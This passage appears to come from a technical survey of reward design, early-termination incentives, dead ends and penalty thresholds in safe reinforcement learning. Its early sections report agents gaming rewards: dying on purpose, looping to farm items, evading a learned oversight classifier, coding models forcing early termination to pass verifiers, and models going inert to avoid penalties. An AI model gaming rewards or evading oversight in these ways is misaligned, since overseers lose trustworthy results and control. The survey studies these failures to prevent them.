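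Of three implementations of the same adversarial algorithm, two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, while the third succeeded on EarlyTerm− and failed on EarlyTerm+. A researcher who tested any of them on only one task could have mistaken its bias for skill. A method that learns rewards from preferences between behaviours ranged from random to expert performance because it compared only segments of equal length, which gave it no information about the value of ending early.

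### Documented exploits

In the Atari game Road Runner, the player is a bird that scores points by eating seed and knocking out a coyote that chases it. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes agents that get themselves killed at a precise moment in order to repeat part of Level 1. They score more this way than on Level 2, which takes them a long time to master.

Saunders and colleagues tried penalising every death on Level 1. The penalty was 15,000 points larger than the best score the agents had reached without oversight, so no death could produce a net gain. Deaths became much rarer but never stopped. In Pong, where they penalised the agent for moving its paddle too low, they traced a similar failure to the agent forgetting how bad the mistake was and having to repeat it occasionally to relearn this. When they switched off learning and made the agent always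 take its most probable action, it stopped attempting the mistake. A penalty large enough to outweigh any gain from a mistake can therefore still fail to prevent it while the network keeps training.

Researchers trained a classifier on 4.5 hours of human oversight to block fatal moves. After 16 million frames, the agent got around an early version of the classifier by running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote.

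Other agents refuse to finish the episode. In a boat race described in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), the agent earned rewards for collecting items as well as for winning, so it kept circling a small area to collect the same items. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) recounts an experiment with the game Montezuma's Revenge, published by Ibarz and colleagues in 2018. A learned reward gave the agent credit for promising positions, including the top of a ladder on the way to a key. Taking the key would have completed the level and ended the rewards, so the agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

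Safety signals can have the same effects. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) describes an extra reward meant to keep an agent away from deadly states. One version of this reward was slightly negative on every step, so ending the game was optimal.

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, studied a simulated spacecraft that has to land. A simulated supervisor stopped the craft whenever it descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid these stops learned to stay away from the ground. Agents that were also rewarded for staying close to an earlier, partly competent policy learned to land.

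*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) calls this failure in language models the inaction trap. Li and Shi trained a model to write formal proofs, penalizing each step that produced an error and giving no reward for success. Its success rate fell to essentially zero in all three runs, because a model that attempts nothing makes no errors. Adding credit for good steps rescued only one run in three.

A penalty need not cause inaction if the agent still earns reward for the task. On command-line tasks, Li and Shi kept the reward for the outcome and penalised destructive commands. Violations fell from 3.7 to 0.7 per episode, and productive actions rose from about 4 to 13. The model solved only about a tenth of the tasks with or without the penalty, so this result is better evidence about harm than about success.

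Partial credit can also lead language models to stall. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that models frequently repeat early steps that earn credit. Its reward subtracts 0.3 for reasoning in circles without reaching the exact answer and 0.5 for omitting the final answer box, but the total cannot fall below zero. This floor weakens the penalties, because a response with 0.2 of credit can lose only 0.2. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) cites reports of coding models that obtained passing scores without correct solutions by making programs terminate early.

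### Giving the ending a value

Formally, an episode that ends moves into an absorbing state, where the agent stays forever and receives zero reward at every step. Kostrikov and colleagues replace that zero with a learned reward. If the absorbing state gives r per step, the discounted reward after the episode ends totals γr/(1 − γ), or 99r at a discount factor of 0.99. The discriminator can then learn whether the expert's episodes tend to end. On tasks where a simulated robot arm had to reach or push blocks, the uncorrected positive reward failed completely with 600 human demonstrations, while the corrected method learned quickly.

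This correction works poorly when an episode can end in several ways. In GoToDoor it succeeded only 26% of the time. The method represents the absorbing state with a single marker and sets every other feature to zero, so a wrong door leads to the same state as the correct, red one. The value of that shared state can then outweigh the difference between the final actions. Jena and colleagues used their own version of the method with a different learning algorithm, which may explain part of the low success rate.

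A designer who writes the reward by hand can give good and bad endings different values. Suppose a fallen robot keeps losing 1 point per step until step 1,000, the longest a trip can last. A fall on the first step then returns −1,000 even before any added penalty, while a delivery on step 50 still returns −50. Falling is no better than wandering until time runs out, so the robot no longer gains by falling early in training, before it has learned to deliver. A small added penalty makes falling strictly worse than wandering.

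### Time limits and shaping rewards

Training programs often stop an episode at a time limit, although the task could continue. Suppose the robot drives in circles at −1 per step, with a discount factor of 0.99. The true value of circling forever is −100. If the program treats the time limit as a real ending, it assigns the last step a value of −1, and the agent learns to underestimate the penalty for circling. The correct treatment, called truncation, adds the discounted estimate of the next state's value, which gives −1 + 0.99 × (−100) = −100.

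Pronovost and colleagues tested the difference on their lander. They set the extra reward for fine-tuning to zero everywhere, so the agent should have kept its original behaviour. When they treated the supervisor's stops as real endings, the agent learned to avoid them even without a penalty, because they cut off the rewards it otherwise expected, and its success rate collapsed. They therefore treat stops as truncations and attach an explicit penalty of 1. This remedy removes only false endings. A fall down the stairs does end the trip, and treating it as a truncation would count future rewards the robot can't earn.

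Shaping rewards can also create false incentives. Potential-based shaping gives each state a score Φ, its potential, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted sum of these additions is γ^T Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). The agent's actions can't change the first state's potential, but they can change which state comes last and when, so the potential has to be zero wherever an episode ends.

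Suppose the mail room and the nearby stairs both have a potential of 50, a fall gives a reward of −20 and ordinary steps give 0. Without shaping, staying in the mail room returns 0 and falling returns −20. With shaping and a discount factor of 0.99, each step in the mail room adds 0.99 × 50 − 50 = −0.5, which comes to −50 over an endless stay after discounting. If the foot of the stairs keeps its potential of 50, a fall on the first step returns −20.5, so falling becomes better than staying. If the potential there is zero, the fall returns −70 and staying is better again.

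Setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode subtracts the same 50 from each return, however the episode finishes. This stops shaping from creating a termination incentive, but it can't remove one that was already there. In the first example, the returns of −21 and −50 would become −71 and −100, and the robot would still crash.

### Termination as a constraint

A designer can also deliberately end the episode whenever the agent breaks a rule. *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to a four-legged robot. A violation ends the agent's rewards with probability δ, though the simulated robot keeps moving. For rules such as not hitting the ground with a knee, δ can reach 1. For softer rules, its maximum rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. Within these limits, δ grows with the size of the violation, so the agent can learn that smaller violations are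 better.

Let G be the value of the current reward and all the rewards that would follow it. A violation multiplies G by 1 − δ, which changes the return by −δG. If δ is 0.25, the agent loses 25 when G is 100 but gains 25 when G is −100. Termination therefore deters violations only when G is positive, and it rewards them when G is negative.

Chane-Sane and colleagues assume rewards of at least zero, and they say this loses no generality for any reward with a lower limit. A designer can add a constant to make such a reward positive. *SoloParkour* (2024) describes a version that adds a survival bonus of 0.5 per step and raises any negative total to zero. That suits a robot that has to keep walking at a commanded speed for a fixed time, but in a task that ends on completion, it brings back the incentive to loiter. If the parcel robot's −1 per step becomes +0.5, delivering in 50 steps returns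 25 and loitering for 1,000 returns 500. At a discount factor of 0.99, the designer would need a delivery bonus above 49.5 to remove that incentive.

Positive rewards are not sufficient either. In simulation on flat ground, two stricter versions of the method earned nothing. One ended the rewards at any violation. The robot had more than 60 constraint terms to satisfy, and Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that it always violated some of them at the start, so it had no rewards to learn from. The other version still scaled δ with the size of the violation but let it reach 1 for every constraint, which they think left too little room to explore. The full method, which sets a lower maximum δ for the softer constraints, earned 683 on average and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. A competing method that builds penalties into the learning algorithm earned 593 and exceeded the limit 8%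 of the time. *LoComposition* (2026) cites a later extension of Chane-Sane and colleagues' method to algorithms that reuse stored experience.

The full method also led to refusals on the real robot, which often would not walk sideways over stairs and succeeded in only 42.5% of attempts. When Chane-Sane and colleagues added a constraint to follow the commanded speed, which made standing still a violation, success rose to 85%. The share of time spent above the torque limit also rose, from 0.3% to 1.8%.

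Even with positive rewards, ending the episode when the agent breaks a constraint doesn't put the constraint strictly first, because the implied penalty is only as large as the reward still to come. A robot that breaks a hard rule with 100 points left to earn risks all 100. Near the end of its task, with 2 points left, it risks only 2, so any shortcut worth more than that increases its total reward.

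## Planning when failure cannot be ruled out

A fixed bonus for a feasible outcome does not shrink as an episode goes on, unlike the reward an agent still has to earn. Suppose a feasible outcome earns M plus an objective score between 0 and B, and an infeasible outcome earns 0. Any positive M ranks every feasible outcome above every infeasible one. But an agent that compares policies by their average reward can still prefer one with a higher risk of an infeasible outcome, as with the robot's four routes.

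### From outcomes to policies

With a feasibility bonus of M = 10 and a maximum objective score of B = 100, a cautious policy that is always feasible but scores 0 on the objective earns 10. A risky policy that is feasible half the time earns 110 if it scores the full 100 whenever it is feasible, and 0 the rest of the time. The risky policy averages 55, so the agent learns it instead of the cautious one.

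To find how large M has to be, let p₁ be the probability that the safer policy is feasible, and p₂ the lower probability for the riskier one. The safer policy averages at least p₁M, because the objective score is never negative. The riskier policy averages at most p₂(M + B). The safer policy is therefore sure to win if p₁M > p₂(M + B), which rearranges to

M > B × p₂ / (p₁ − p₂).

The table gives this bound for B = 100 when the safer policy is always feasible.

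| Feasibility of the riskier policy | M must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 100 |
| 90% | 900 |
| 99% | 9,900 |
| 99.9% | 99,900 |

In a deterministic task such as the routing problem, only the first row matters. In other tasks, the bound grows without limit as the two probabilities approach each other. Many problems need less than the bound, because the safer policy seldom has the worst possible objective score while the riskier one has the best, but a designer who knows nothing about the scores can't assume this.

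For a finite problem, as for a finite list of routes, some finite M is large enough, but it may have to be very large because the smallest gap between two policies' probabilities can be tiny. If two policies differ only in what they do after 20 fair coin tosses all come up heads, their probabilities differ by at most one in 1,048,576. With B = 100, M might then have to exceed 100 million.

### Dead ends with a price

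Planning researchers met the same difficulty in stochastic shortest path problems. In these problems, each action has a cost and a random result, and the planner seeks the policy that reaches a goal at the lowest expected cost. The standard theory assumes that some policy is certain to reach the goal from every state. Dead ends break this assumption because an agent in one can never reach the goal and keeps incurring costs.

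Kolobov and colleagues call dead ends avoidable if some policy is certain to reach the goal from the starting state. Minimizing expected cost, the usual criterion, still works in this case because any policy that risks a dead end has an infinite expected cost. But value iteration, which repeatedly recalculates the cost of every state from the costs of the states that can follow it, never converges because the costs of the dead ends keep growing. Heuristic search instead evaluates only the states that its current best plan might visit, and it stops considering dead ends once their estimated costs are high enough.

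More recent planners often still assume certain success. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs*, Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues (2025) rank several costs by priority but consider only policies that are certain to complete the task. One kind of cost they use measures only the worst single step of a trip. After one risky step, further steps that are no riskier add nothing to this cost, so the agent can keep circling instead of finishing. The researchers prevent this by limiting the number of steps.

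If dead ends are unavoidable, every policy has an infinite expected cost, so expected cost no longer distinguishes a 1% risk of failure from a 99% risk. Kolobov and colleagues offer one remedy for failures with a finite cost and another for failures whose cost is treated as infinite. Someone who misses a concert in another city would lose the price of the ticket, so a cheap flight with a risky connection can be a better choice than a private jet. Climbers on Mount Everest can die if they fail, so they treat the cost of failure as infinite.

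The obvious remedy for the concert is to charge a fixed penalty D for reaching a dead end, but this can make a state from which the goal can still be reached cost more than a dead end. Suppose D is 100, and the only action in some state costs 10.1, reaches the goal with probability 0.1 and otherwise leads to a dead end. The expected cost of that state is 10.1 + 0.9 × 100 = 100.1, which is more than the penalty. Kolobov and colleagues say that raising D cannot resolve this paradox, but in their example the cost of the action rises along with D. If the action still costs 10.1, any D above 101 restores the order. Their example does show that no single D avoids the problem in every case. Another practical obstacle is that dead ends aren't known in advance.

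Their solution is to cap the cost of every state at D:

cost of a state = the smaller of D and the lowest expected cost of continuing.

This is equivalent to adding a "give up" action in every state, with a penalty of D, that leads straight to the goal. Every state now has a certain way to finish, so ordinary algorithms work again and the planner no longer needs a list of dead ends. However, the agent may give up when success is still possible. If the parcel robot can use only the 40-minute courtyard route and D is 30 minutes, it abandons a delivery it was certain to make.

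### Dead ends without a price

For the climbers, Kolobov and colleagues rank policies by their probability of reaching the goal. They break ties in favor of the policy with the lower expected cost over its successful attempts. This is a lexicographic order on policies, and they compute the best policy under it in two stages.

The first stage finds P*, the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal, for every state. At the goal, P* is 1. For any other state, it is the average P* of the states the best action may lead to, weighted by their likelihood. These equations can have false solutions. For example, waiting in the mail room leaves the robot where it was, so a probability of 1 for the mail room satisfies its equation even if every route is dangerous. The algorithm has to find and remove such loops.

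The second stage discards the dead ends and every action that would lower the goal probability. It then minimises cost in a modified problem that represents only successful attempts. If an action leads from state s to state s′ with probability T, the modified probability is

T × P*(s′) / P*(s).

Suppose an action is equally likely to lead to a state with a 90% chance of success or to one with a 30% chance. The overall chance of success is 60%. Among successful attempts, the action led to the better state with probability 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 75%. If the remaining costs are 10 from the better state and 30 from the other, the average over successful attempts is 15, rather than the 20 that equal weighting would give. Waiting never lowers the chance of success, so the first stage allows waiting forever, but the second stage rules it out because each wait adds to the cost.

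Kolobov and colleagues also state that every finite problem has a threshold above which any finite D gives the same optimal policies as the infinite penalty. A large enough D outweighs any saving from a riskier policy. In their example, a risky action costs 1 and reaches the goal half the time, while a safe action costs 3 and always reaches it. With D = 4, the risky action's expected cost is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the two actions tie, and a planner might return a policy that fails half the time. With any larger D, only the safe action is optimal.

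The theorem must be qualified when no policy is certain to succeed, because the finite penalty also counts the costs of failed attempts. Suppose the robot can head for a lift that works half the time. If the lift works, the delivery takes 2 minutes and is safe. Otherwise the robot must use a ramp, which takes 40 minutes and ends in a fall one time in five. The alternative is a corridor that takes 20 minutes and ends in a fall one time in ten. Both plans fail 10% of the time. The infinite-penalty criterion compares only successful trips, which average 18.9 minutes with the lift plan and 20 with the corridor, so it selects the lift. A finite penalty D counts all trips, which average 21 minutes with the lift plan and 20 with the corridor, so every large D selects the corridor.

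*GUBS* (Freire and Delgado, 2017) proves that a large enough penalty favours the policy more likely to reach the goal, and that it favours the lower-cost policy when both are certain to succeed. *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* (Trevizan et al., 2017) sets out a later lexicographic criterion that also minimises cost among the policies with the highest success probability, but includes the cost of reaching dead ends.

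In practice the difference may rarely matter. Kolobov and colleagues tested 21 problems from planning competitions, most of them with unavoidable dead ends. They chose a penalty of D = 500 after looking at the problems, and it gave a policy optimal under both criteria in every case. The finite-penalty method was at least ten times faster. Its advantage was greatest where the agent could avoid every dead end, because the two-stage method then had to examine every reachable state and action to confirm that success was certain.

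When the penalty D was set to 500 million instead of a modest value, running times changed by a factor of at most 1.5. The planner had heuristics that recognised most dead ends and immediately gave them a cost of D. Without these heuristics, it had to raise the cost of a dead end step by step, and running times grew by orders of magnitude. A reinforcement learning agent usually starts without such heuristics, so these timings are weak evidence of how fast it would learn with a huge penalty.

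Kolobov and colleagues knew that a penalty D of 500 was enough because they had also solved the problems with an infinite penalty. They knew of no principled way to choose D in advance. Freire and Delgado's proof gives a sufficient value, the safer policy's expected cost divided by the difference between the two policies' probabilities of reaching the goal, but a designer rarely knows that difference before solving the problem.

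### What a tiny gain in success can cost

Suppose one policy reaches the goal with probability 0.9 at a cost of 1,000, and another with probability 0.89 at a cost of 1. Strict priority selects the first policy. Over 100 attempts, it succeeds one more time on average, but the total cost of the successful attempts rises from 89 to 90,000. Freire and Delgado prove that strict priority can require an arbitrarily large extra cost for an arbitrarily small gain.

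One example is a person who wants to cross a river above a waterfall. Swimming is risky, but less so further upstream, and there is a bridge 10,000 metres away. If safety has strict priority, the person must go to the bridge, even if swimming from 9,999 metres is almost perfectly safe. Crispino, Freire and Delgado, in *Compromissos arbitrários entre custo e probabilidade à meta*, give the example of a traveller with a flight to catch. To maximise the chance of being on time, the traveller may have to leave for the airport immediately, however many hours remain, and pay any price for a taxi that is slightly more reliable than the bus.

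A finite penalty D avoids these extremes but offers no guarantee in a new problem. For any D, Freire and Delgado construct a problem in which the route certain to succeed has a cost greater than D, so a risky, low-cost action is preferred. A designer who wants one setting for many problems must therefore choose between a rule that ignores cost and a penalty that may be too small.

### A limit on how much cost can matter

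GUBS, short for Goals with Utility-Based Semantics, is Freire and Delgado's way out of this choice. It scores an attempt with total cost C as

u(C) + K if it reaches the goal, and u(C) if it does not.

The function u falls as the cost rises but stays between two fixed limits. If K is larger than the distance between these limits, every success scores higher than every failure, whatever the costs. An agent then maximises the average score, as it would with an ordinary reward.

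K plays the part of M in the earlier calculation, and the range of u plays the part of B. If the range is 1, a policy with goal probability p₂ can beat one with a higher probability p₁ only if

p₂ / p₁ > K / (K + 1).

With success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.89, any K above 89 guarantees that the more reliable policy ranks higher, even if its cost is a million times as high. The condition is the same as before, except that the designer now fixes B by choosing u rather than taking it from the problem. The guarantee therefore also holds for problems that nobody has examined yet. Setting K to 99 keeps at least 99% of the best achievable success probability in any problem.

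For example, let K = 100 and u(C) = e^(−0.1C), which falls from 1 towards 0 as C grows. The policy with cost 1,000 averages 0.9 × 100 = 90.0, and the one with cost 1 averages 0.89 × 100.9 = 89.8, so the extra percentage point of reliability outweighs the extra cost. If the lower-cost policy succeeded with probability 0.899, it would average 90.7 and rank higher.

Crispino and colleagues compare criteria by the fraction of the best achievable success probability that each one guarantees in every problem.

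| Criterion | Guaranteed fraction | Can a large saving outweigh a tiny loss of success? |
|---|---|---|
| Highest goal probability, with or without cost as a tie-break | 100% | No |
| Finite penalty D | None | Yes |
| Discounted cost | None | Yes |
| GUBS | Any fraction below 100%, set through K | Yes |

The guarantee covers the worst case, and actual results can be much better. Freire and Delgado tested a river problem in which the bridge route was certain to succeed, at a cost of 201. With K = 1, the guaranteed probability of success was only about 50%, but the agent's actual probability was above 96% at all three current strengths they tried.

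To use GUBS as a step-by-step reward, a designer can give a reward of u(C + c) − u(C) for an action with cost c when the agent has already accumulated cost C, and a reward of K for reaching the goal. The step rewards then add up to the right total. However, the guarantee assumes that an agent that fails keeps accumulating cost forever. If a fall ends the episode instead, the robot keeps the high utility of a short, low-cost trip. K must then exceed 1 / (p₁ − p₂), which raises the threshold in the example from 89 to 100.

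The reward depends on C, so the agent has to keep track of C as it accumulates, and its best action can change as C grows. With the four routes from the first section, K = 10 and the same u, the side corridor initially scores 0.99 × (10 + e^(−2)) = 10.034 and the courtyard scores 10 + e^(−4) = 10.018, so the robot takes the corridor and accepts a 1% risk of falling. If it has already wasted two minutes, both utilities shrink by the same factor, so the time saved adds less to the corridor's score and the courtyard scores higher.

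Freire, Delgado and Reis (2019), in *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability*, prove that with an exponential u this shift always ends in strict priority. Once the accumulated cost passes a threshold, the agent maximises the probability of success and uses cost only to break ties. The algorithm can therefore find an exact solution by first solving the lexicographic problem that applies above the threshold, then working backwards through every lower cost level. It needs a lot of memory because it stores a separate decision for each state at each level. *Compromissos arbitrários* reduces the computation with a heuristic search, and *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion* addresses planning while the agent acts.

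Whether the cost already incurred should affect the choice depends on what the cost represents. If a parcel loses most of its value in the first half hour, it makes sense for a robot that is already late to stop hurrying, but if each minute costs the company the same amount, the time already lost is irrelevant. To represent a constant cost per minute, u would have to be a straight line, which has no lower limit, and the guarantee requires one.

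The exponential utility also encourages gambling on cost. With the values above, an even chance of a cost of 0 or 200 has an average utility of about 0.5, while a certain cost of 100 has a utility of almost 0. In the river's strongest current, GUBS agents had a lower probability of success than finite-penalty agents with the same average cost. The difference shrank when Freire and Delgado made u fall more slowly.

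### Dead ends inferred from patient data

All these methods assume that the planner knows the probability of every result of every action. No one knows these probabilities for a patient in intensive care, and doctors can't try dangerous treatments to learn them. A medical dead end is a condition from which death follows whatever the doctors do next. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, tried to infer dead ends from the records of 19,611 patients with sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), of whom 1,881 died.

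Fatemi and colleagues trained two networks on the same records with different rewards and no discounting. One reward is −1 for a death and 0 otherwise. The value of a treatment is then minus the lowest achievable probability of death after it, so a state where every treatment has a value of −1 is a dead end. The other reward is +1 for recovery and 0 otherwise, which makes the value the highest achievable probability of recovery. One network would be enough if its values were exact, so the second is there to catch errors in the first. Neither reward includes an objective such as the cost of care or the length of stay, so the designers did not have to weigh a penalty for death against such an objective.

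"Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments" derives a limit on how often doctors should choose each treatment. If a treatment has at least an 80% chance of leading to death or a dead end, they should choose it at most 20% of the time. This is weaker than strict priority, under which doctors would always choose the treatment with the lowest risk. In a dead end, the limit is zero for every treatment, so it can't help doctors choose between them.

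In practice, Fatemi and colleagues raised a red flag when the median estimate across the 25 possible treatments showed a risk of death of at least 25% and a chance of recovery of at most 75%. That is far from certain death, and they warn against reading a flag as proof of a dead end. Among patients who died, 32.6% stayed under a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors. The flags also identified 2.7% of the patients who died as being in a dead end up to 48 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. Because far more patients survived, these rates would produce about eight correct flags and five false ones across the whole test group of 282 deaths and 2,660 survivors.

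A flag meant to mark a dead end is clearly a mistake if the patient survives, but a death doesn't prove the flag was right, since another treatment might have saved the patient. The records also include patients whose care ended at their own request. Fatemi and colleagues cite doctors' notes about moving to comfort care as confirmation that dead ends exist. These notes show the doctors saw little hope, but stopping treatment also makes death more likely. Doctors also give stronger treatments to sicker patients, which can make the treatments look more dangerous than they are. Fatemi and colleagues leave these causal questions to later work and did not test the method on data from another hospital.

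Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, estimated a distribution of outcomes for each treatment and judged the treatment by the average of its worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth. On records from 6,188 patients, this method gave warnings 10 hours earlier on average than the previous method. It also separated patients who died from survivors more accurately, scoring 0.79 rather than 0.66 on a standard measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, its warnings also came earlier for patients who survived.

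The focus on worst cases may explain little of this gain. Each outcome is either −1 or 0, so with exact estimates the average of the worst tenth would depend only on the probability of death, and the new measure would amount to a stricter threshold. A 5% risk, for example, would give −0.5. Killian and colleagues also added a training penalty that lowers the estimates for treatments that are rare in the data. With only that penalty added, the older method reached 0.77.

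Another option is to build an explicit model from the data and use it to evaluate policies. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) uses a sepsis model with 717 states, 716 of which represent groups of similar patient conditions. The only reward is +1 for survival, so a policy's value is the patient's probability of survival under it. A verification program can calculate such probabilities directly, but their accuracy depends on how well the model groups patients.

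For robots that learn without anyone resetting them, even a small risk of a dead end adds up. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) calculates that with a risk of 0.1% per step, a robot has only a 37% chance of still being able to continue after 1,000 steps. The paper also describes a problem with detectors that search for changes that would look wrong in reverse. They cannot distinguish an object that has fallen out of the robot's reach from one resting safely on a table, because both lie still and a recording of either looks the same in both directions.

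Current AI agents also have trouble recognising dead ends. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on puzzle games played through the screen. In one game, a legal move can make a level impossible without warning, and this happened in 173 of 439 attempts by agents. It also happened to a human player in 52 of 69 attempts, but the player restarted and eventually solved every level. The agents mostly interpreted the rejected moves that followed as missed clicks. When the researchers told them the position was lost, they restarted, but most then played into another dead end.

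*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) proposes that, before the agent acts, the planner calculate the cost of undoing each possible result of the action. If the planner cannot guarantee recovery within an acceptable budget, the agent can ask a human before acting.

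## Calculating a penalty large enough for safety

A designer rarely knows in advance how likely each policy is to succeed, but may know how quickly a mistake turns into a failure. If a car approaches a pedestrian too fast, the collision comes within the time the car would need to stop. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) uses this delay to calculate a large enough penalty.

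### A penalty from the time until failure

The designer specifies the failures, such as a collision, but doesn't need to know which other states make failure unavoidable. The calculation assumes only that an action always has the same result in a given state and that, once failure is unavoidable, it happens within H steps whatever the agent does.

An agent that fails stays in the failure state forever and receives −C at every step. C has to be large enough that the best possible result of a fatal action is worse than the worst possible result of a safe one:

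- After a fatal action, the agent can at best collect the highest reward, r_max, for H steps and then −C forever. The discounted total is (r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H) / (1 − γ).
- After a safe action, the agent can avoid failure forever. Even if it receives the lowest reward, r_min, at every step, its total is r_min / (1 − γ).

The safe action therefore wins if

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and H = 10, C has to exceed only about 0.106. C can be this small because the agent receives the penalty at every step forever after failing. The discounted penalties are equivalent to a single penalty of 10.6 at failure, slightly more than the 10 points the agent could collect before failing.

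If we lower every reward by one point, so that rewards lie between −1 and 0, the threshold rises to 1.106 per step, or 110.6 as a single penalty. The spread of the rewards is the same, but a surviving agent may now lose a point on every step, so the penalty also has to outweigh what the agent would gain by crashing to avoid those losses.

Thomas and colleagues built the formula into a learning algorithm that recalculates C from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far. The algorithm trains several models to predict the results of actions, and the agent practises on their ten-step predictions. They tested it on four simulated robots, after removing the usual bonus for staying upright so that the task reward would not already encode safety. The agent did as well as or better than agents trained with several earlier safety methods, and committed a fraction of their safety violations.

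These experiments don't test the safety theorem directly, because the theorem covers an agent that judges each action by the worst of its models' predictions, and the tested agent used the average. Using the worst prediction seemed to make the agent too cautious to explore. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) adapts the same argument to agents that learn only from stored data, and sets a ceiling on the estimated reward value of unsafe actions.

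### The threshold for a single penalty

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) analyses the more common design, in which the agent receives a penalty p once, when it fails. The analysis starts from the viability kernel, the set of all states from which some controller can avoid failure forever. For the car, the kernel contains every combination of speed and distance at which it can still stop in time.

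Their theorem assumes that a doomed agent fails within T steps. There is then a finite threshold p*, and with any larger penalty, every optimal controller stays in the kernel and earns as much as a safe controller can. This is the lexicographic order. In discrete time, the threshold is

p* = [R_doomed × (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in) / γ − V_min] / γ^T.

The terms have the following meanings:

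- R_doomed is the highest reward available in any doomed state. Multiplied by the fraction after it, it gives the most the agent can collect between leaving the kernel and failing.
- R_out is the highest reward for an action that does not lead into the kernel, and R_in is the lowest reward for an action that does. Their difference is the most the agent can gain on the step when it leaves. The formula divides it by γ because it comes one step earlier than the other rewards.
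- V_min is the lowest value of any state in the kernel when the agent acts as well as it safely can. The lower it is, the larger the penalty has to be.
- Dividing by γ^T compensates for the discounting of a penalty that comes up to T steps late.

The table compares the two calculations for rewards between 0 and 1, a worst safe value of 0 and failure within 10 steps.

| Discount factor | C per step (Thomas and colleagues) | C as a single penalty | p* (Massiani and colleagues) |
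|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.106 | 10.6 | 12.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.87 | 18.7 | 22.9 |
| 0.5 | 1,023 | 2,046 | 4,095 |

The last two columns differ only because the formulas use different counting conventions. Thomas and colleagues count the ten steps from the fatal action. Massiani and colleagues count them from the first doomed state, one step later, and also let the agent collect a reward in the failure state. If H is 11 instead of 10, the single penalty is exactly 1 below p* in every row.

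The assumption of a longest delay does not hold in many standard models of smooth motion, where a system that starts closer to the edge of the kernel takes longer to fail, with no upper limit. Massiani and colleagues reply that such models are often wrong about this, because real systems near the edge fail sooner than the equations predict.

### Why short-sighted agents need huge penalties

With a discount factor of 0.5, a penalty that arrives 11 steps after the fatal action keeps only 1/2,048 of its weight. A penalty of 4,095 therefore counts for about 2 points when the agent chooses that action, just enough to cancel the reward the agent could collect on the way to failure. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty keeps about 90% of its weight. Allowing one more step before failure would roughly double p* in the first case and add only about 1.1 to it in the second.

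A designer can reduce the penalty needed by applying it sooner. Massiani and colleagues recommend penalising the first doomed state when one leads to another. The parcel robot, for example, could lose points as it goes over the top step instead of at the foot of the stairs. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) also finds that an earlier penalty may help, and that the smallest sufficient penalty can grow exponentially with the length of the longest path through doomed states.

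Making the agent more far-sighted lowers the required penalty only up to a point. Massiani and colleagues describe a robot on a shelf that loses 1 point per unit of time until it reaches the far end. If it rolls off the near edge, it gains 1 point per unit of time while it falls. The fall takes one unit of time and crossing the shelf takes five. Their continuous-time formula uses a time horizon, the time in which discounting shrinks a reward to about 37% of its value. With a horizon of 0.2, the penalty has to exceed about 59, and with a horizon of 1, about 4.4. But with a horizon of 10, the threshold rises to about 5.4, because the robot gives more weight to the points it would lose crossing the whole shelf.

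The penalty needed can depend as much on the task reward as on the discount factor. In another example, a satellite has to hold its orbit without crashing or drifting out of radio range, and the discount factor is 0.6. If the satellite earns a point only in the exact target state, any penalty above zero is enough, because a satellite that can no longer be saved never earns the reward. If it earns a point whenever it is near the right distance, whatever its speed, the penalty has to be 111, because a satellite moving too fast to be saved can still collect points as it passes through the rewarded region. A reward that subtracts points for high speed and thruster use requires a penalty of 136.

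A designer who finds that the agent needs a huge penalty might do better to change the task reward. Adding reward in safe states or subtracting it in doomed ones never raises the threshold, but doing this reliably requires some knowledge of where the kernel ends. The agent can help find this boundary if the task reward is set to zero everywhere. Any positive penalty then gives doomed states a negative value and leaves safe states at zero, so the value function shows which states are in the kernel.

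### Why the threshold assumes certain results

Raising the penalty above p* never changes the best behaviour, because an agent in the kernel can reduce its risk to exactly zero. It then never incurs the penalty, so a larger one lowers the value only of doomed states.

This separation disappears when outcomes are random. If the parcel robot's wheels sometimes slip, every route may carry some risk, and a larger penalty lowers the value of all of them. The choice then depends on differences in risk, as in the probability-gap condition for planning. Massiani and colleagues prove their theorem only for deterministic dynamics. They expect it to extend to random dynamics if there are states from which the agent can avoid failure whatever disturbance occurs. If there are no such states, they expect penalties to do harm and suggest a limit on risk. However, a penalty alone does not reliably solve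 a problem with a nonzero limit.

Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to actions with random results but did not test it. They treat an action as acceptable if the lowest achievable probability of failure after it is below some limit p. They assume that any unacceptable action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q. Their bound on C divides by qγ^H − p, and the derivation works only if this denominator is positive. But they also note that q cannot exceed p, which would make the denominator negative. With rewards between 0 and 1, no positive C would then satisfy their condition.

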